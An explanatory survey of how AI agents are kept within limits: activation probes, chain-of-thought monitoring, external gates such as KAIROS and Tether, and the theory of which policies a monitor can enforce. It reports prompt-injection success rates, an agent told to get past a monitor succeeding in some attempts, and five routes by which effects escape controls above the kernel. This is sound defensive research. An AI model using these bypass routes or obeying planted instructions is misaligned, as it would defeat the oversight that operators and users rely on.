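# External enforcement and internal monitoring of AI models

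## Enforcement, monitoring and where each sits

External enforcement and internal monitoring are two ways of keeping an AI model within limits. External enforcement is software outside the model that allows, blocks or replaces the model's actions, regardless of the computation that led to them. Internal monitoring reads the numbers the model computes as it runs and raises an alarm when they resemble those that accompany a violation. Both matter most for agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools so that their outputs cause actions. While a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent may send a payment before anyone reads about it.

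### From tokens to activations

A language model reads and writes tokens: words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. It turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. One comes from attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), put into words:

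vector after the layer = vector before it + attention's addition + feed-forward addition

These vectors are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software uses those probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. At one vector per layer, that is about 131,000 numbers for each token and 131 million for a thousand-token prompt. No person can read that many directly, so an activation monitor uses a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, to reduce them to a score. The final position is a natural place to apply the probe because only the activations there can reflect the whole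 input. Reading activations requires access to the machine that runs the model.

### The agent loop

A model on its own produces only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits structured requests for other code to carry out and never runs anything itself. That code, the harness or runtime, is ordinary software.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents a general version of this loop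 as an algorithm that also stops when it reaches a maximum number of steps. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each may produce an effect, a change outside the model such as a sent email or a deleted file.

A small example will serve throughout. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, imagines an assistant with one tool for sending email and another for transferring money. It works under three policies, a policy being a rule about which sequences of effects are allowed:

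- **P1:** never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **P2:** never let the day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a fixed cap.
- **P3:** once the user revokes access, send nothing further.

A check needs different information to apply each of these. P2 requires a running total of transfers to each recipient. With a cap of $1,000, a $400 transfer is allowed in the morning but is a violation in the evening if $700 has gone to the same recipient in between. P3 depends only on whether the user has revoked access. P1 requires a person or a system to judge whether the body of an email contains personal data, which depends on what the text means.

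### One email, from prompt to effect

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send an invoice to a new accountant. The invoice includes a customer's home address, and the accountant is not on the approved list, so sending it would break P1. Between the developer's training of the model and the email's arrival, a check could sit at any of these places:

| Place | What a check there works from | What it can do about the email |
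| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Example outputs, before anyone uses the model | Make the violation less likely |
| Activations | Vectors, as the model computes them | Raise an alarm, or halt the model if an engineer has connected the alarm to a stop |
| Written reasoning | The text the model writes before it acts | The same |
| Output text | Tokens as they appear, or the finished text | Block tokens, or reject the text |
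| Tool call | Tool name, recipient, body | Allow, block or replace the call |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Refuse the operation or kill the program |
| Network | Where the connection goes | Refuse the connection |

The table omits the prompt because a prompt can't enforce a rule by itself. Many operators write P1 into the standing instructions, but the rule then works only as far as the model follows it. Pirch and colleagues make this point about the instruction files of popular open-source agents, where security guidance works only through the model and later text can override it. Codex has both a sandbox, which restricts the files and connections a command may use, and a message in its prompt describing that sandbox. Deleting the message would leave the restrictions in place. Bolin adds that the sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running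 commands, and that tools from other suppliers need their own guardrails.

Moving a check outward along this path lets it cover more routes but gives it less information about each action. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's output can become an effect, and eight arrangements of controls, from none to enforcement in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A gateway between the agent and its remote tools receives the full request, including the tool, the file and the arguments. The kernel receives only the fact that some program opened the file, mixed in with the activity of unrelated programs and with no record of which tool or conversation was behind it. Yet the kernel position covers 13 of the 15 routes outright, while the plain gateway covers one. For the invoice, a check at the tool call can compare the recipient with the approved list and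 examine the message body, while a check in the kernel has little more to go on than a connection to a mail server.

Combining checks can still leave gaps. When Toyoda and colleagues ran an agent with both its own permission system and a gateway, eight of 15 test actions took effect without any policy evaluation because they passed through neither. The test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the coverage figures for the other 11 come from analysing the designs and have not yet been tested.

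### Reading what the model writes

The written reasoning in the table is easy to confuse with activations. It is text: many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading that text for signs of a violation. In the invoice case, the assistant might write that the accountant is not on the list and that it will send the file anyway. A monitor, usually another language model, could flag that sentence before the assistant makes any tool call.

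Chain-of-thought monitoring works well when the text is informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists what it requires of the model. The model has to write its reasoning down and need to do so for hard tasks, and the text has to be readable and match the computation that took place. The monitor also has to catch the harmful cases and do better than it would from actions alone.

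The condition that models need to write out their reasoning has weakened recently. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessors, and that it can complete many more tasks without writing any. An earlier OpenAI result was more reassuring. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested 13 models on instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, and found that no frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The two findings are compatible, because a model may be bad at disguising its reasoning on request and still have less need to write any. A large part of the case for reading activations is that they exist whether or not the model writes anything down.

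### Stopping and observing

From here on, enforcement means control that can stop an action before it takes effect, and monitoring means observation that may raise an alarm. They differ in what happens after detection, so a very accurate detector may still be only a monitor. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) distinguishes the probability of detecting a violation from the probability of acting on the detection. In every agent framework Wang tested, the probability of acting was close to zero by default, because the controller received a safety flag and executed the action anyway.

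Monitoring can be useful even when it cannot stop an action. OpenAI uses a monitor to review the actions of its staff's coding agents afterward. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests. Whether later review is enough depends on the action's effect. A bad code edit can often wait for review because someone can undo it, but a transfer over the cap usually cannot. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) reserves run-time checks for rules where the event is observable before it happens, the rule is definite enough to apply, the interruption is tolerable and later review would come too late.

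It is tempting to assume that outside means enforcement and inside means monitoring, but the distinctions cross. OpenAI's coding monitor sits outside the agent and only observes. A gate, which is a component outside the model that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action, also sits outside, and it enforces. On the inside, an activation monitor that writes scores to a log observes, and the same monitor enforces once an engineer connects its alarm to a switch that halts the model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that kind of connection for written reasoning: the monitor stops the model when the text turns to a specified dangerous capability. (The terminology does not help. A reference monitor, the standard term in computer security for a gate that meets certain strict conditions, is an enforcer despite its name.)

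Location still matters because fine-tuning, which is further training by whoever holds the model, removes enforcement mechanisms inside the model, while controls in the surrounding platform can survive it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes some of these internal mechanisms among the twenty it lists for governing models in use, which it sorts into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Being outside is also a matter of degree. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that a monitor which is itself a language model is outside the agent but takes in the text of the action it judges. Text that misleads the agent may therefore reach the monitor too.

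*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six forms of enforcement other than refusing an action outright: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it and rolling it back. Rollback is possible only when the action's effect is reversible, which excludes actions such as sending an email.

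"Process-level enforcement" is a looser term. Here it means rules applied to the steps a running system takes, such as emitting tokens, calling tools and moving data, but not to the reasons behind them. In research on training, such as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), "process" refers to rewarding intermediate reasoning steps instead of final answers. In *Quine* (2026), a process is a running program with limits imposed by the kernel, and NVIDIA advertises a product that enforces policy "outside the agent process". The meaning used here is closer to what *The Two Boundaries* (2026) calls effect governance. That paper also warns that enforcing a policy perfectly does not correct a bad policy.

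### How often a check is wrong

A check on P2 uses arithmetic, so its result is correct if the records are. Checking P1 requires a judge, a learned classifier that estimates whether an email breaks the rule and will sometimes be wrong. Judges and activation monitors both produce a score and trigger an alarm when it reaches a threshold.

Take ten invented emails to unapproved recipients, four of which contain personal data. Suppose a judge gives those four violations scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.30, and gives the six harmless emails 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.60, the judge flags three of the violations and one harmless email. The miss rate is the share of violations it fails to flag, here one in four, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, one in six, or about 17%. (The share of alarms that are false is a different number: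 one of the four alarms, or 25%.)

Lowering the threshold to 0.30 catches every violation but also flags two of the six harmless emails. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarms but misses half of the violations. To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The four violations and six harmless emails make 24 pairs. The violations scoring 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all six harmless emails, the one at 0.65 outscores five, and the one at 0.30 outscores four, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

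Which threshold to use, and whether any threshold is good enough, depends on what happens after an alarm, so a good AUROC is not enough to decide either. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a monitor that is useful despite many false alarms because having the model try again takes few resources. The same monitor might be unusable if each alarm froze a customer's payment until a person looked at it.

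Ray shows that, for a single decision with fixed information, there is a best possible trade-off between misses and false alarms that no rule or combination of rules can improve on. Extra information never worsens that trade-off and sometimes improves it. Activations are extra information, since a check at the tool call has only the finished request.

Two questions remain. Can engineers make the outer check cover every route by which the model could send an email or payment? If they can, does anyone still need to look inside the model?

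## When an external check can be trusted to hold

Security engineers faced this question of coverage in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and paid a panel of experts to work out how. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), explains that a user who can write programs on a shared machine can try to change or get around the operating system that keeps users apart. Controls at the time were designed to contain accidents, and the panel saw little chance of securing such systems by adding protection afterwards. An agent that can run commands is in much the same position as that user, whether its actions come from an attacker's instructions, a flaw in its training or a mistake.

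### Three conditions for a gate

The study's remedy was the reference monitor, a gate that is always invoked, tamperproof and small enough to verify. All three conditions also apply to AI agents.

A gate is always invoked if nothing can produce an effect without passing through it. Engineers call this complete mediation. A gate on the assistant's email tool does not provide complete mediation if the assistant can also run a script that connects directly to a mail server.

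A gate is tamperproof if the agent cannot change the gate, its policy or the records it uses. If the approved list for P1 is a file in the assistant's working folder, the assistant could add the new accountant to the list, and the gate would apply the altered rule. P2 has the same weakness if the running totals are in a database that the assistant can edit. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running the agent inside a small virtual machine and keeping the monitor and its policy outside it, on the host computer.

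The size condition matters because people need to examine the gate to find out whether the other two conditions hold. Attacking it is not enough. Anderson's panel considered "tiger teams", groups who try to break into a system to expose its flaws, and pointed out that a failed attack leaves the system's security unknown. At the time, every tiger team the panel knew of had succeeded. People can read through a few thousand lines of ordinary code and sometimes prove things about them, but nobody can do that with the billions of weights in a language model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) rules out language models in all five parts of a gate that people would have to trust: the parser that reads requests, the policy engine, the component that labels data and checks where it flows, the adapters that carry out approved calls, and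 the log.

### The argument for enforcing outside the model

Bhattarai and Vu's case for external enforcement has three premises:

1. Text from an untrusted source can steer a model that reads it.
2. No text can steer a check that does not interpret text.
3. Every effect passes through the check.

If all of these premises are true, the rule holds whatever the model was trying to do. The conclusion needs only the two premises about the check. The premise about the model explains why training the model to behave well is not enough.

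Text can steer a model because instructions and data reach it as one stream of tokens. Labels marking who wrote a passage are tokens too, so nothing in the input reliably records where the text came from. Bhattarai and Vu conclude in a theorem that if a system uses content alone to decide what counts as an instruction, some attacker's text will pass for one with non-zero probability. They only sketch a proof, and the probability may be tiny.

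Models differ widely in how often they follow planted instructions. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) gave four models a support ticket containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund, along with some harmless lookups, in 95 of 100 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and Khan tried only one ticket, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting it. Better models follow planted instructions less often, but it still isn't safe to assume they never will.

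Bhattarai and Vu argue that alignment research will not fix this, because even a perfectly aligned model cannot check where a token came from. They seem right about that limit, but it does not always matter, since a model that declines odd payments no matter who asks for them has no need to check. Training cannot guarantee that a model will always decline, however, and they argue that even a 5% attack success rate is too high when one success can leak a password.

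The check they propose is a command gate. The deployer writes down a finite list of action types, the kinds of value each one takes, and a function that returns a decision:

decision(action, parameters, context) = allow or deny

The model proposes an action from the list. Ordinary code evaluates the function and, if it returns "allow", a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real tool call. For P2, the action is a transfer, the parameters are the recipient and the amount, and the context includes the day's total to that recipient. The gate adds the amount to the total and denies the transfer if the result exceeds the cap. It does not use text from emails or the model's reasoning in that sum.

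They prove that if the gate is implemented correctly, meaning that it is deterministic, contains no language model and mediates every action, then no sequence of model outputs can bring about an action that is off the list or that the function denies. This conclusion follows almost immediately from the condition, so the theorem is useful only to the extent that the condition can be met. It still makes clear that a gate offers a guarantee about authorization and not about the model's behavior. The model may keep proposing forbidden transfers, and it may do harm with permitted ones, for example by sending $900 to a fraudster under a policy that limits only amounts.

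A check that ignores wording can still fail because of its other inputs. The agent chooses the parameters, and other software supplies the context. If the records list one supplier under two account numbers, the gate keeps two running totals and the supplier can receive twice the cap. P1 is harder still because it needs a judge, and a judge that reads the email can be swayed by its wording, which is the weakness the gate was supposed to remove. Bhattarai and Vu avoid this by labelling data at its source. Their gate refuses any email whose body includes content labelled confidential unless an explicit, logged release step came first, so it depends on the labels being right.

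Bhattarai and Vu ran no experiments, but they set three targets: no forbidden calls executed, fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked, and a typical decision in under 50 milliseconds. These targets are useful for judging the systems that followed.

### Whether every effect passes the gate

In practice, the premise about coverage is the weakest of the three. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which specifies how software should approve high-risk actions, states that a decision to allow an action does not show that the action depended on the decision. For example, money might have moved by another route, or before the decision arrived.

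Khan found the second of these failures in widely used software. Developers build agents with toolkits called agent frameworks, which usually include ways to stop an agent, such as a pause for human approval, a cancel function or a time limit. Khan tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The first tests used small scripted workflows with no language model, so that any failure had to come from the framework.

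Five of the six frameworks can pause before an action, while the sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after the tool has run. In all five, the pause stopped only the branch that had asked for approval. If the same step contained another action, that action took effect while the reviewer was deciding, and a rejection came too late to prevent it. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the pause took effect during it, and none of the 694 scheduled after it did. A faster reviewer would not have helped, because the action finishes before the framework accepts any decision.

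In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, resuming after approval repeated work from before the pause, so an effect could happen twice. In several frameworks, an action completed after the software had reported the run cancelled or timed out. The frameworks did not all fail in the same places, which suggests that developers can avoid at least some of these faults.

Live models triggered the approval failure as well. Khan ran each of four models 300 times across three tasks chosen because they tend to provoke it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. Whenever a model requested the actions together, the framework let the action through. Khan then repeated the runs with SoundGate, a separate program that must admit every effect before it happens, and the count fell to zero.

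How often this happens in ordinary use is less clear. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. None of the 71 batches that included an action needing approval paired it with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches. When Khan wrote tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 incidents of related failures. None of them involved an action going through while a reviewer was deciding, though a reviewer might never notice that. Whether the pause holds still depends on how the model groups its actions, and an external check is meant to work without relying on the model's behavior.

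SoundGate's guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the gate (complete mediation). The kernel can enforce this for network connections by refusing any that bypass the gate, but the deployer has to arrange it for shared files and for messages between programs on the same machine. The zero in 1,200 therefore shows that the gate works when every effect passes through it, but not that every effect does so in a given deployment.

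Toyoda and colleagues' software, guardscope, tests an external control by replaying a fixed set of 15 actions, without a language model, and comparing the control's own log with a kernel sensor's record. Before each run, the control must refuse a forbidden test action, because a control that has started but is not yet enforcing would look like one that misses everything.

Their analysis of the designs found five routes that escape every control placed above the kernel:

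- file and network operations that a tool performs directly, inside the agent's own process;
- requests passed through a helper program on the same machine;
- jobs handed to a scheduler to run later;
- processes that keep running after the tool call has ended;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

None of these routes crosses a checkpoint above the kernel, so combining several controls above the kernel does not cover them. A kernel-level control can cover almost all routes in principle, but ActPlane, the only one in the tests, checked just seven of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message because a kernel control checks only the operations for which its developers have installed a hook. "Checked" here means only that the action reached the control, which can still make the wrong decision about it.

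A deployer could instead list the routes and prove that the gate covers them all. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) takes this approach for agents that can use a screen, a command line, a programming interface, a script or a tool server. A sound check on one of these interfaces gives little protection if an agent can reach the same data through another. For example, an agent that is blocked from sharing a private folder through a guarded dialog box might still share it with a typed command. The paper's reference system covers 12 kinds of effect across five interfaces, or 60 routes, and proves that every listed route crosses the gate. Each approval is valid for only one route, so an agent that gets approval on the screen and then switches to the command line has to ask again, because the command may have different default settings. The proof applies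 only to the listed routes, and any unlisted route remains open.

### From declared actions to real effects

A check at the tool layer receives only what the agent declares. The declaration describes the effect of sending an email fairly well, but for a script it describes only the start of a program, which may go on to read files, open connections and start other programs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) adds that it is often hard to tell from a command's text what the command will do, and that running it to find out may already cause the harm.

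KAIROS moves the check to the edge of the virtual machine that contains the agent. The machine has three connections to the outside: the working folder, the network and the terminal where the user types. A tool call, a typed command and a script that the agent wrote all arrive at that edge as the same file operations and network requests. The agent needs no modification, so the approach also works for closed-source agents. Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees that hold regardless of what the agent does:

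- every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor;
- no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it;
- an effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These assume that the three connections are the only ones, that the host computer and monitor work correctly, and that the company serving the model is not helping the attacker, because traffic to it passes without a decision. Hempel and colleagues also leave out escapes from the virtual machine and hidden channels. Complete mediation is therefore still an assumption, but it now concerns one boundary instead of every tool the agent might use, which makes it much easier to inspect.

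The other change is that KAIROS can defer a decision. A monitor that can only allow or refuse has to decide when the request arrives, often before there is enough evidence. KAIROS first refuses any request that an explicit rule forbids. It then releases a request if the values that steer it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the data it carries is cleared for its destination. It defers everything else. For example, a request to send only public data is released immediately if the user named the address, but deferred if the address was found in an email.

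In the invoice example, the operator might have marked the customer records as sensitive without writing an explicit rule against sending them. The user named the accountant, so the recipient is allowed, but the accountant isn't cleared to see the customer's home address. The monitor holds the request and gives the assistant a stand-in reply so it can keep working. Before the email goes out, a second language model or a person reviews the request and everything that has happened since, then releases or refuses it. File changes similarly wait in a temporary copy of the folder. Some requests can't wait, such as fetching a page the assistant needs for its next step, so the decision on those has to come before the assistant continues.

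The second model reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to mislead it. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting the model decide only what the policy deferred and never letting it overturn a refusal. Their three guarantees hold even if the model decides badly, but authorization suffers because the monitor may release the wrong effects.

The authorization tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the material an agent reads during its tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the attacker's goal succeeded in 47.0% of cases without a defense and in 2.7% with KAIROS. The agent completed 85.1% of its ordinary tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% without. A stricter version that refused everything the policy deferred completed only 42.7% of tasks and was no more secure, as far as one run of each could show. The benefit of deferral is therefore that it keeps the agent useful.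 Results were weaker in harder settings. An attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of attacks, compared with 52.4% without a defense. On open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% reported for an undefended agent, because later steps often depended on an effect that the monitor was still holding.

None of these figures comes from a test of the boundary itself. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so no effect crossed a virtual machine's boundary, and Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event for the monitor. At a real boundary, the monitor would receive file paths and web requests instead of named tools, and its policy could express fewer rules. The researchers also timed the real mechanism, which added about two milliseconds per file operation and about one millisecond per request.

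### What a proof about a gate covers

Formally verifying an external check used to take an enormous amount of work. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years and produced 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). A kernel is an obvious candidate for such effort because so many of a program's effects have to pass through it.

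Language models can reduce the work of writing proofs. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that they are unusually well suited to this task because their mistakes do no damage. A proof checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model.

Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, applies proof to the policy. It runs each of the agent's commands in a disposable layer over the file system, records the requests the command makes to the kernel, and holds its network traffic at a proxy. It translates this record into a sequence of 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload. A policy engine then allows or denies the sequence. If the engine allows it, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise, Tether discards both.

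The engine labels every file, and the labels travel with the data. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may upload a status report but not a company's server inventory. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory into the report, which makes the report sensitive. When the agent runs the same upload command again, Tether denies it. A gate that checked each command separately could not distinguish the two uploads.

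Sistla and colleagues wrote the engine in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker. They proved some results about the engine in general, for example that no permissive rule can override a policy marked as required and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they tested, including that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context and never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover sequences of actions of any length, which testing cannot do.

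Sistla and colleagues then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of agents doing software and system-administration work. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked something in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 4.7%. Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the same attacks with a false-alarm rate of 9.7%. When given Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The gap in attacks caught was smaller on LinuxArena, one of the two benchmarks, where Auto Mode with the policy caught 143 of 145 and raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether.

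The evaluation favors Tether in two ways. First, the result covers only the 344 attacks in which Tether could trace and model every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other involve attacks that a monitor can recognize only by understanding content, such as a harmful edit to a file that the agent may edit. Second, they refined the shared policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so Tether may perform worse on unfamiliar tasks.

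The proofs cover the abstract actions but not the translation of kernel requests into those actions. If the translation misses a copy, the engine applies its rules correctly to an incomplete record of events. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated workflows and with an agent instructed to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after three rounds of fixes. This is encouraging, but Anderson's panel considered a tiger team's failure to break a system weak evidence that the system is secure. SoundGate has a similar gap. Khan's proofs cover a model of the gate's core, and the evidence that the running program matches the model is a comparison over 12 million operations that found no differences.

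Any proof about software assumes that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes. Tether's guarantees also assume that the operating-system kernel, the tracing software, the proxy and the Lean compiler work correctly.

Misconfiguration is a more ordinary source of failure. Tether relies on labels that people assign to files and network addresses. If nobody labels the server inventory as sensitive, the agent can upload it even though all seven theorems hold. Writing good policies is slow even for specialists. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop.

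The specification, which is the statement being proved, may also differ from what the user meant. Suppose an engineer proves that the assistant's transfers to one recipient never exceed $1,000 on any calendar day. The assistant could send $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after, and the proof would still be valid. Whether that breaks P2 depends on what the user meant by a day, and the user has to settle that before anyone can prove that P2 holds.

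## Which rules a check on actions can enforce

A gate cannot enforce every rule, even if the rule's meaning is clear, every effect passes through the gate, and the gate never makes an error. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. If payments are irreversible, no gate can enforce this rule without also blocking legitimate payments. Whether a gate can enforce a rule depends on when a violation becomes final. Computer scientists had worked out most of the theory behind this before language-model agents existed.

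### Traces, prefixes and safety properties

A trace is the sequence of actions a system takes. It may be infinite, since many programs have no fixed end. A prefix is any finite beginning of a trace. A policy divides traces into acceptable and forbidden ones.

Suppose the cap in P2 is $100, and the assistant sends one recipient $60 and then $50 on the same day. The two transfers form a bad prefix, a finite beginning of a trace that no later action can make acceptable. A prefix that still has an acceptable continuation is a good prefix. A policy is a safety property if every trace it forbids starts with a bad prefix. Each violation of such a policy therefore happens at a definite point, and a check just before that point can prevent it.

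P2 and P3 are safety properties, but the confirmation rule is not. If the assistant pays a supplier and then does other work forever, the trace breaks the rule, yet the violation never becomes final because the assistant could still confirm at the next step. The confirmation rule is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning has some acceptable continuation. ("Safety" has only its technical meaning here. A rule that a hospital alarm must eventually reach a doctor is a liveness property, however many lives depend on it.)

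### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and reference monitors work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps taken so far in the current run, not on what the program will do next or might have done in other runs. It also has to reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties.

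A monitor with access to only one run of a program cannot enforce some policies that organizations care about. One example is a rule that the assistant's emails must reveal nothing about a salary file. An email reveals something about the file if it would have been different had the file contained other numbers, so checking the rule requires comparing several possible runs. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, such as forbidding all messages once the program has read a file. This takes only two memory states, "no file read yet" and "file read", but it also stops harmless messages.

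Sistla and colleagues' Tether makes the same compromise with finer-grained labels. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether labels the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script copied nothing. It therefore doesn't miss any flow it can trace, but it raises some false alarms.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the monitor cannot stop time to prevent it. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can prevent the violation by stopping the program. A rule that an agent must answer every customer within an hour has the same problem, since a gate can block a bad reply but cannot make the agent write a good one in time.

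Several of these monitors running together enforce all of their policies at once, so an operator can write P2 and P3 separately and give each its own small check.

### What holding actions back adds

A monitor could respond less drastically than by stopping the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled monitors that can delete actions from a program's output, insert new ones, or do both. They called the most powerful version an edit automaton.

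Even an edit automaton, which can suppress and insert actions, enforces only safety properties if it must pass on each acceptable action before considering the next and the program can attempt any sequence of actions. Once it has altered the beginning of a sequence, it can no longer pass that sequence on unchanged if the full sequence turns out to be acceptable.

A monitor can enforce many more policies if it can delay actions. It deletes actions as they arrive, while the program continues as if they had happened, and reinserts them once the held sequence becomes acceptable. In Ligatti and colleagues' example, a customer at a market must pay for any apples taken. If the payment comes first, the monitor holds it until the customer takes the apples, then releases both together. They proved that, for programs that always finish, some edit automaton can enforce any policy that applies to each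 run separately, provided that software can decide whether a run is acceptable and that doing nothing is acceptable.

Rules are harder to enforce on programs that run forever. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that holding back actions works for what they called renewal properties. Under such a policy, an infinite sequence of actions is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

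Whether the confirmation rule qualifies depends on what each confirmation covers. If one confirmation covers all earlier payments, each confirmation brings the trace back to an acceptable state and the monitor can release what it holds. If every payment needs its own confirmation, the assistant might always start a new payment before confirming the last. Every payment would eventually be confirmed, but at least one would always be outstanding, so the monitor could end up holding payments forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this point with files or other resources that a program must eventually close.

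Holding back an action also requires that nothing outside the monitor depends on the action having happened. A monitor cannot report an email as sent, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. A payment has the same problem if its confirmation must include the bank's receipt number.

KAIROS and Tether also delay effects. In Tether, the delay does not make more rules enforceable, because each action in a command must still comply with the policy when its turn comes.

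### The exact limit for a gate on irreversible actions

Ray asks what remains possible when the gate has to decide before each action and cannot take any effect back. The answer depends on two requirements that Ligatti and colleagues also used:

- **Soundness:** whatever the agent proposes, the effects that get through never form a bad prefix.
- **Transparency:** if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate lets every one of them through unchanged and without delay.

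Enforcement, in Ray's sense, requires a gate to be both sound and transparent. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a gate can be sound by blocking everything or transparent by allowing everything.

Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that a gate can run a fixed set of yes-or-no checks on each action, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list, and that the results are always correct. The gate also has a memory made up of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, including one for each recipient if needed. Under those conditions, the gate can enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property that permits at least one trace and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognize the policy's good prefixes. The policy must permit at least one trace because a gate can't comply with a policy that forbids everything, including doing nothing.

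One direction of the proof shows how to build a gate that enforces a safety property. The gate keeps track of the prefix so far in its memory. When the agent proposes an action, the gate checks whether adding it would produce a bad prefix, and blocks it if so. The gate is sound because a trace can break a safety property only through a bad prefix, which the gate never allows. It is transparent because a compliant trace has only good prefixes, so the gate doesn't block any of its actions.

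Conversely, no sound and transparent gate, however sophisticated, can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. Suppose one did. Then some forbidden trace would have no bad prefix, so at every step an acceptable continuation would still exist. If the agent proposed that trace one action at a time, the gate would have the same information at each step as if the agent were following an acceptable trace, so transparency would require it to allow the action. It would therefore allow the whole forbidden trace, which contradicts soundness.

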